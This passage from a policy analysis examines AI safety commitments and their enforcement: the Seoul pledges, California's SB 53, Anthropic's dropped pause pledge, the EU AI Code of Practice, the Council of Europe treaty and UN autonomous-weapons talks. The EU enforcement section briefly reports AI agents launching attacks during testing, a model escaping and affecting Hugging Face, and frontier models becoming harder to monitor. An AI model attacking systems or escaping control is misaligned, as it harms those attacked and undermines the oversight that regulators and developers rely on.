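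The letter led Google to tell TIME that it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received it only after the release. Google had previously withheld this information, and the parliamentarians got it by holding the company to a clause with no legal force. The effect is small but easier to trace than most in this field.

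Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, which it released on 18 November 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, reported that developers were already reading a leaked copy of the model card that morning. The same month, the company published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which gave results for each of its risk thresholds and described safety tests by independent groups. The report did not name the groups, and the blogger Zvi complained that readers could not verify who they were.

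The improvement did not extend to every release. When Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, it again published no safety results at first. According to Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google held that its framework did not require any, though it had run extra tests and would share them. Under its April 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google still involves outsiders only "where required or appropriate".

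The letter may have contributed to the better report in November, but European law is a more likely cause. The report refers to "systemic risk assessment" and "risk acceptance criteria", terms from the EU's code of practice that do not appear in the Seoul text.

Other companies did not receive similar letters for similar conduct. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Joseph Miller, PauseAI's UK director, said the group had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London. When no one is assigned to monitor a voluntary text, scrutiny depends on where campaigners happen to be. Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed real regulation.

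### California and New York

Two American states have since made publishing a framework a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Subject | Seoul text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one by February 2025 | Publish one, follow it, and review it every year |
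| Thresholds | The company chooses | The company chooses |
| Report on a new model | No date | At or before release |
| Outside evaluators | Explain "how, if at all" they are involved | Report the extent of their involvement |
| Changes to the framework | Publish with reasons | Publish with reasons within 30 days |
| Unsafe models | Do not develop or deploy them | No ban |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

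California fixed the two weaknesses that the Gemini dispute had exposed. A developer must now publish its report when it releases a model, and making a model available to others counts as a release, whatever the developer calls it. But legislators did not adopt the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below set thresholds.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53, the law California adopted after the veto. The final version of the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report serious incidents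 within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. The RAISE Act's fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

Only the less demanding promise became law. All the leading American developers had signed the more demanding one in Seoul, but their support evidently did not make it much easier to enact.

Neither law mentions Seoul in its requirements. California's legislators did include a finding that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The finding refers to the practice that the Seoul text had spread, but not to the text itself. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, had similarly defended SB 1047 by saying that it required only the safety testing that large developers had repeatedly promised.

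Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and the bill would have required developers to have a written safety protocol. Legislators could have taken that idea from Anthropic or OpenAI rather than from the Seoul commitments. The commitments probably did weaken opposition to such requirements, because it is awkward for Amazon or Meta to call a framework impractical after publishing one.

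A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. The penalty could also give companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, since the state can fine them for breaking those promises. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, but Stelling and colleagues preferred to score its older voluntary policy because the older policy was more comprehensive.

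### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Two months later, Anthropic weakened the voluntary policy as well. Since September 2023, it had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training or deploying more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, Anthropic dropped that promise for cases where it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

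Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said one-sided commitments made little sense while rivals were racing ahead. Anthropic also said that the science of evaluation was too immature to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, that no single company could achieve some of the security it had planned, and that governments had not passed the rules it had hoped for.

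Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, thought the change showed how badly risk assessment methods were lagging behind the models. He welcomed the emphasis on transparency but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. Other critics saw a breach of trust, since people had worked for Anthropic and defended it partly because of the old pledge.

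Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, and the tariff model of Downs and colleagues supports it, but the argument was just as true in 2023. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing, so a pledge to pause matters most when a rival is close behind. The new policy drops the pledge in that situation.

The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which has no exception for companies with close competitors. Anthropic could reply that the text allows approaches to evolve if a company explains why, and that it did explain. On that reading, a signatory can cancel any of its promises by publishing a reason. On a narrower reading, companies may change how they keep risk below their thresholds but must still keep it there. The narrower reading seems more natural, but nobody has the authority to decide which is correct.

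Anthropic was not the first to do this. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards at all of them as each cites the others. Since October 2024, Anthropic had reserved the right in its policy to relax its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. The February change greatly widened that exception. METR counts four more versions of the policy since then, so anyone who wants to hold the company to it must first check which version applies.

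### Was Seoul substitutive?

Floridi classifies the Seoul Ministerial Statement as substitutive, meaning that it takes the place of enforcement. This classification seems right, since the ministers missed their own deadline and nothing followed. But Floridi also credits the Statement with securing the companies' commitments, which were a separate text with a different history.

The Seoul commitments do about as well on his four indicators as the OECD principles, which he considers arguably iterative. They gave sixteen named companies specific duties and required them to report publicly by a set date, but included no timetable for a binding successor and no date for reviewing the text itself. Some supporters still expected a law to follow. Yoshua Bengio said at the signing that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI,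 called them a foundation for domestic regulation.

Floridi warns that companies can cite voluntary safety policies as proof that regulation is unnecessary. In this case, governments regulated anyway and wrote the companies' own practice into law. This is evidence against seeing the promise to publish frameworks as a substitute for regulation, though California might have required frameworks even without that promise.

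Floridi's view holds up better for the promise to stop. Two governors rejected a binding version, and Anthropic, which had made the promise first, then retreated from it. There is no good evidence that the Seoul text caused either result, since the governors were worried about innovation and Anthropic faced competition. But a reader who took the 2024 announcement at face value would have thought that sixteen companies had agreed not to build models they could not make safe. Floridi calls this kind of false reassurance a governance illusion, and on this point the description fits.

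## The EU Code of Practice and the Council of Europe treaty

No regulator could enforce the promises that companies made in Seoul. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is also voluntary. It draws partly on the Seoul commitments, and its signatories promise to write a much similar safety framework. But the same companies have binding duties under the AI Act, and they can use the Code to show that they have met them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, instead adopted a binding treaty, the 2024 Framework Convention on AI. Once enough countries have ratified it, the treaty binds those that have, but each can choose how to deal with private companies.

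### How the drafts of the Code changed

Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". These are risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities and could seriously harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The 13 independent experts who drafted the Code had to turn this definition into a list of risks for every signatory to assess.

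| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six, including large-scale discrimination | No second tier |
| Second draft, December 2024 | A main list that included nuclear risks and loss of human oversight | "Additional risks for consideration", such as those to fundamental rights |
| Third draft, March 2025 | A main list without discrimination or privacy | Discrimination and privacy on an optional list |
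| Final Code, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | The provider considers five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, and decides which are systemic |

In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the drafters had made it optional to assess discrimination and harm to privacy, although the Act's preamble gives both as examples of systemic risk. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also complained, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they told Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, that assessing risks to rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary" and insisted that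 the legislators had never intended this.

CDT thought the drafters had read the Act too narrowly, but there is a reasonable argument for the drafters' reading. If a systemic risk has to come from advanced capabilities, a lot of discrimination doesn't qualify, because even a weak model can reject job applicants unfairly, whereas only a very capable one could help someone design a pathogen. But the same definition includes fundamental rights, so the drafters could hardly leave them out altogether.

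*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the final list as a compromise. The drafters restored fundamental rights as something a provider must consider, using the five types of harm in the Act's definition. But the four specified risks barely touch on rights, except under harmful manipulation. A company that considers discrimination and concludes that it isn't systemic need do nothing more about it.

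The Commission may still expect more than the code requires. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A voluntary code cannot amend a statute, so the Commission could in principle fault a signatory for neglecting a risk that the drafters had demoted.

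The optional list also affected external evaluation. Civil society groups argued in a joint letter (CDT, 2025) that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had chosen to identify. The final Code requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model unless the provider can show that it is about as safe as one already assessed, or that it looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is easier to check because a provider that advertised for evaluators can produce the advertisement.

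The third draft was weaker than the second on reporting. *EU AI Act*, a commentary by the AI platform Hugging Face, notes that the second draft encouraged larger companies to share their evaluations, while the third discouraged it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, complained that providers would have to disclose little more than contact details. According to a summary by the legal publisher LexisNexis, the drafters also dropped key performance indicators and gave providers more freedom in how they met the Code's aims. In the preamble to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters described their work as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying.

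The final Code has fairly firm rules on reporting to the regulator. A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, its safety framework and a report on each new model, normally by the time of release. The signatory must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public gets much less than under California's law, because a signatory has to publish only summaries, and only when this would help assess or reduce systemic risk.

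Advocacy groups and members of parliament pressed to restore what the drafters had cut, while much of the pressure to cut came from industry. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Meta had complained that the Commission's work on these models stifled innovation. A public complaint does not prove that a company obtained a particular change. Correspondence between companies and the drafters would be better evidence.

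### Why a company would sign

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. A company that sells such a model in Europe must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the company signs the Code of Practice.

Those duties are broad, and the company has to convince the AI Office that it has met them. A signatory can show that it followed the measures in the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission has suggested a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code, so a company that refuses to sign may still have to assess itself against the Code.

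Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission accepted that they might need time to carry out some measures, such as those on cybersecurity.

Following the Code is evidence of compliance with the Act, but the Commission can still find it insufficient. Both *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describe the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", which means that the regulator treats a company as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary. But the Act gives that presumption only to companies that follow the EU's formal technical standards.

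### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies and organisations that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but objected to other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

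Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The members of parliament had complained that a draft fell short of the same Act. Both complaints could be right, because the Code might require too much on one subject and too little on another.

The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026 either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These gaps matter less than they would in a summit declaration, because the Act's duties apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, whether or not it signs. The main effects of refusing are that the company has less legal certainty and the Commission lacks an agreed standard for judging it.

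### What the Commission can demand

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. It can also demand documents and order a company to correct a problem. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a violation.

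The Commission used these powers within weeks. Virkkunen confirmed in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had sent questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but she didn't name them. It asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitored a model after release. It also sent separate requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies.

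It is a little unclear how binding these first requests were. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as legally binding and dates them to 29 August, three days after Euractiv reported them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, companies must supply the information that the Commission formally requests, but a company that ignores a first request receives another before it risks a fine. The pressure to answer the first request therefore came largely from the prospect of a second request and then a fine.

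In October the AI Office turned to the attacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had carried out during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but providers must also assess risks that arise from a model's development. A Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

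This dispute also affects the value of the Code. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the lawyers are right about the Act, it would not require those assessments before a model's release, and that part of the promise would be no more enforceable than the Seoul commitments. OpenAI may also have a second defence, because the attack on Hugging Face took place in July, before the Commission could impose fines.

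In November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the two companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, published by the technology site KultureGeek.

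By early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission had not fined anyone, and its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

An investigation could take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. This would make it harder for a company to escape a penalty through delay. But a fine imposed in 2031 for a model from 2026 would do little to reduce the risks from that model.

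### Whether signatories have changed their conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public, according to Commission officials quoted in Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. This is consistent with the companies' promise to report serious incidents. However, the officials described the briefings as voluntary, and both companies were about to disclose the incidents anyway. The early notice may have given regulators a few days to prepare.

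Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, which borrows terms from the Code, is probably better evidence. But it is hard to say whether Google wrote the report because it had signed the Code or because the Act would have required similar work.

Comparing Meta with Google could help separate the Code's effect from the Act's, because Meta has the same statutory duties but did not sign the Code. If Meta also gave the AI Office a full report on each new model and admitted outside evaluators, the Act would probably deserve most of the credit for those practices. If signatories did clearly more than Meta, the Code might deserve some of the credit, although companies with better safety practices may have been more willing to sign.

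Mistral would be another useful case, because it signed the Seoul commitments and then published no framework. If it wrote one after signing the Code, that would suggest that a regulator's backing had made the difference. But signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office and may not have to publish them, so outsiders might not see the improvement. The AI Office could help by publishing how many frameworks and model reports it has received, and how many arrived late.

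The copyright requests show that a binding duty doesn't guarantee compliance either. The Commission sent them to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Some of these companies may have had an excuse, since providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For the others, the binding duties seem to have achieved little in a year without enforcement.

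In November 2026 three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders, with supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they wanted the Commission to enforce both the Act and the Code in full. They also warned that the most demanding duties rely on providers' self-reporting, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has added 38 staff to oversee compliance, but the Commission will need people to run difficult tests as well as read reports.

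### The treaty's clause on private companies

The Council of Europe began with a stronger draft of its convention, which at the start of 2023 covered both public bodies and private companies. According to press reports at the time, the United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Israel, wanted the treaty to apply only to public bodies unless a country chose to include companies. The European Commission opposed a general exemption for companies, and dozens of civil society groups publicly urged negotiators to reject one.

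The campaigners had limited access to the talks. According to the Council of Europe, representatives of business, civil society and universities contributed as observers. But from early 2023 governments did the detailed drafting in a group that excluded these observers at the United States' request.

In the final text, Article 3 requires a country to apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, the country must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's main chapters to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, and it can change its declaration later.

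A government might declare that a voluntary agreement with AI companies was an appropriate measure. Other parties could object that this fell short of the convention's purpose, but the convention leaves such disputes mainly to negotiation. It also exempts national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, worried in March 2024 that the treaty's provisions were so general that countries would apply them differently. Defenders could answer that the United States, where most frontier developers are based, would probably not have signed a treaty limited to governments willing to regulate companies. The United States signed this one in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it.

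The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU in May. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, so it did not yet bind anyone more than two years after it opened for signature. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three member states.

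The Council of Europe says the convention has the support of "all G7 members". This is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, which have not signed separately.

Only three signatories have declared what they will do about companies. Norway will apply the convention's main chapters to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, which it adopted before signing, so its ratification seems to require little or nothing new of companies that already obey the Act. The other 18 signatories don't have to declare anything until they ratify.

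### Which of the two protects more

The Code currently gives much more protection than the convention against severe risks from frontier models. Its signatories include most of the leading American developers, it specifies what they should test and report, and an authority that can fine them is questioning them. A country could ratify the convention without requiring developers to do any of this.

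The Code's advantage comes mainly from the Act, without which it would be a more detailed version of the Seoul commitments. Meta and OpenAI would still have to assess systemic risks if there were no Code, but they could argue for longer about what an adequate assessment was. The voluntary Code is most useful for turning this general duty into a procedure that a regulator can check. The regulator may, as the members of parliament feared, treat the procedure as sufficient even where the Act requires more.

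The convention may do more outside the EU, and for different problems. If a country with no AI law ratified it, a welfare office that used AI to detect fraud would have to manage the risks to people's rights and give those it harmed a way to complain. The Code would not help them. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, and supporters there presented it as a way to place the EU's existing policies in an internationally recognised framework (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

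The convention could also eventually protect the AI Act a little. The EU has already postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, and President Trump accuses it of using its technology laws against American companies. Once the convention is in force, if the EU repealed the Act's duties on AI companies, it would have to meet its treaty obligation another way. But the replacement could be considerably weaker, because Article 3 allows "other appropriate measures" and lets the EU amend its declaration at any time.

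## Autonomous weapons talks under a consensus rule

The Council of Europe could have adopted a stricter clause on companies and gone ahead without the United States. Supporters of binding rules in the UN talks on autonomous weapons cannot go ahead without objectors while they stay in those talks, because any one of 128 governments can block a decision. In November 2026, around 100 governments wanted to start negotiating a binding text, but the conference agreed to something weaker.

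An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates the weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose remote pilot chooses the target, time and place is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

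### How the convention works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty adopted in 1980. Its separate protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and treaty supporters want to add one on autonomous weapons. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could let the others adopt one and stay out. But the parties decide by consensus whether to negotiate a protocol, so a state that wants no new standard can keep negotiations from starting.

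The convention has a partial way around this. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, pointed out that Article 8 lets a state or group of states send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a protocol. He must notify all the parties and, if a majority agrees, convene a conference. However, the same article requires that conference to adopt a protocol the way governments adopted the convention, by consensus, so a majority that started negotiations would struggle to finish them.

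Even routine business can go ahead only if nobody objects. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on UN meetings. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, in which they set the dates for 2026.

### The eleven guiding principles of 2019

The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts open to all of them, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The group works under limited mandates, which the parties must agree to renew. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument that would guarantee "meaningful human control" over how a weapon selects and attacks targets. The experts did not agree to this and instead wrote ten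 "possible guiding principles". In November 2019 the parties adopted those ten and one more, on the interaction between humans and machines.

The first principle is that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, continues to apply fully to autonomous weapons. Under other principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, and states must check whether a new weapon would be legal. States should also consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists obtaining the technology. The last principle is that the convention is an appropriate framework for dealing with autonomous weapons.

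Most of this restated states' existing obligations. The phrase "meaningful human control" is missing. Under the principles, human-machine interaction should ensure that a weapon is used lawfully, but how much interaction that takes depends on "a range of factors", including the circumstances and the weapon. An officer who approves every strike and one who launches fifty drones and watches a map could both claim to meet this standard.

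Treaty supporters and opponents have both cited the principles. In 2020 nine states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and Mexico, submitted a joint commentary on four of them and used it to argue for more detailed rules on human control. Opponents can cite the first principle, since a new treaty may seem unnecessary if existing law applies fully. Reuters (2026) reported that Russia and the United States were still arguing in March 2026 that existing law was enough. The principle does not settle whether it is, because a government can agree that the duty to protect civilians applies to autonomous weapons and still want a rule on how predictable a weapon must be before anyone uses it.

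The last principle has probably helped opponents most. Russia has objected to work on the subject in the UN General Assembly, where it has no veto, arguing that the convention is the right forum. At the Review Conference of December 2021, the parties agreed only to recognise the 2019 principles and again called the convention the right place for the subject, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. States that wanted a treaty had by then twice endorsed a forum where other states could block it.

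### How the experts' text lost some of its content

Russia, the United States, India and Israel were the main opponents of a treaty mandate in 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), which counted 40 countries in favour of new law. The United States suggested spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct. Few states supported this, and Human Rights Watch argued that voluntary measures would allow widespread use of autonomous weapons. The conference told the experts to spend ten days in 2022 considering proposals and working on "possible measures".

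In 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task and three years to do it. Reaching Critical Will thought that, after a decade of talks, only a mandate to negotiate would be a meaningful advance. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told other diplomats in Geneva that the longer mandate let the experts concentrate on producing a tangible outcome.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft the experts kept revising, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The experts had provisionally agreed on this description by December 2025, and by the summer of 2026 the draft also contained several prohibitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, urged the experts to keep the prohibitions and warned them not to narrow the description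 (ICRC, 2026).

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, after Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the final version lost:

- references to the design and development of weapons
- all international law except humanitarian law
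- the reference to ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The first and last cuts probably matter most. If the rules cover only use, a state can build and stockpile a weapon it could never lawfully fire, and may be tempted to fire it in a crisis. If nobody can trace why a weapon selected its target, an investigator will struggle to show that anyone broke the law. The text kept its description of the weapons and its statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch considered the text weakened but good enough to start negotiations from.

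### The Review Conference of November 2026

Review conferences take place every five years, so this was the best opportunity for a decision since 2021. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a mandate to finish a protocol within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The Red Cross wanted governments to negotiate in 2027.

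Support had grown quickly. In November 2025, 44 states backed a working paper, including France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, all of which have large arms industries. By September 2026 Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention, a majority of its members. At the conference the number was around 100, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, supported a protocol or was at least open to one.

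Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a binding instrument. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Diplomats then argued over a few words through Friday night and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, told the broadcaster RTS that some delegations refused to have the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The experts may recommend what legal status it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

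| Mandate | What states are to do | What they are to produce | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate" | "possible measures" | Open |
| Adopted in 2023 | "further consider and formulate" | "a set of elements of an instrument" | Open, "without prejudging its nature" |
| Proposed in 2026 | Negotiate | An instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons | Binding |
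| Adopted in 2026 | "elaborate" | An instrument | Open, with a recommendation from the experts |

The new mandate is a step forward from the 2023 one, which UN (2025) repeats. The experts previously had to list what an instrument might contain, and now they have to draft one. They can also discuss whether it should be binding, which the earlier mandate told them not to prejudge.

The adopted mandate omits two terms from the seven-state proposal, "negotiate" and "legally binding". The second omission is more serious. Without a commitment to a binding result, a delegation can work on the draft for two years and then propose adopting it as a declaration. Omitting "negotiate" matters less because diplomats who argue line by line over a draft are negotiating, whether or not the mandate uses the word. UN bodies have also used "elaborate" for treaties. When the Human Rights Council started the talks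 on a business and human rights treaty in 2014, it told a working group to "elaborate an international legally binding instrument".

### Two verdicts on the compromise

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", and so did Thöni. Nakamitsu acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026, but said the possibility of one was "still open" (A News). The Swiss foreign ministry described the mandate as one to begin drafting, in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

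The Red Cross said governments missed an opportunity by not making clear from the start that the result would be binding (ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the agreement a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

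The officials were comparing the mandate with the previous one and the critics were comparing it with the proposal, so their judgements conflict less than they seem to. Neither comparison shows what else the parties could have agreed on. Russia and the United States had opposed binding rules for at least five years and were unlikely to change their minds that week. Within the convention, the realistic alternative was probably no mandate or a repeat of the old one. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

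The critics have a stronger case about what happens next. The 2028 decision will also need consensus, so opponents can block a recommendation for a binding protocol and keep removing content from the draft, as they did in September. The forest talks had a five-year deadline for considering a legal framework, but it made little difference because the opponents were still there when it arrived. Guterres, one of the most prominent supporters of a treaty, leaves office at the end of 2026.

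The Red Cross had also complained of "missed opportunities" in 2021.

In the five years between the two complaints, the experts produced a draft that 100 governments were willing to negotiate from, so the weak mandates of 2021 and 2023 achieved something. Whether they did more good than harm depends on what supporters would have done without them.

The fight over the mandate also held up other work. Nakamitsu said procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules, at a time when conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing.

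### Leaving the consensus rule behind

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. The General Assembly decides by vote, and in October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The UN has 193 members, which leaves 30 others. Even if all 30 belong to the convention, more than 90 of its 128 parties must have supported the resolution.

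The total has hardly changed since 2023, when 164 states supported the first such resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). But that resolution only stressed the need to address the problem, so about as many states now support a stronger request. The 163 states would not necessarily all ratify a treaty, because voting for a resolution requires very little of a government, and some of them may want an instrument only if their rivals accept it too.

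The Assembly has adopted a blocked treaty before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to three within a week. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could do something similar in 2028 if the experts have a good draft by then. That possibility is probably the best argument for taking part in the new talks, and a reason to resist further cuts to the text.

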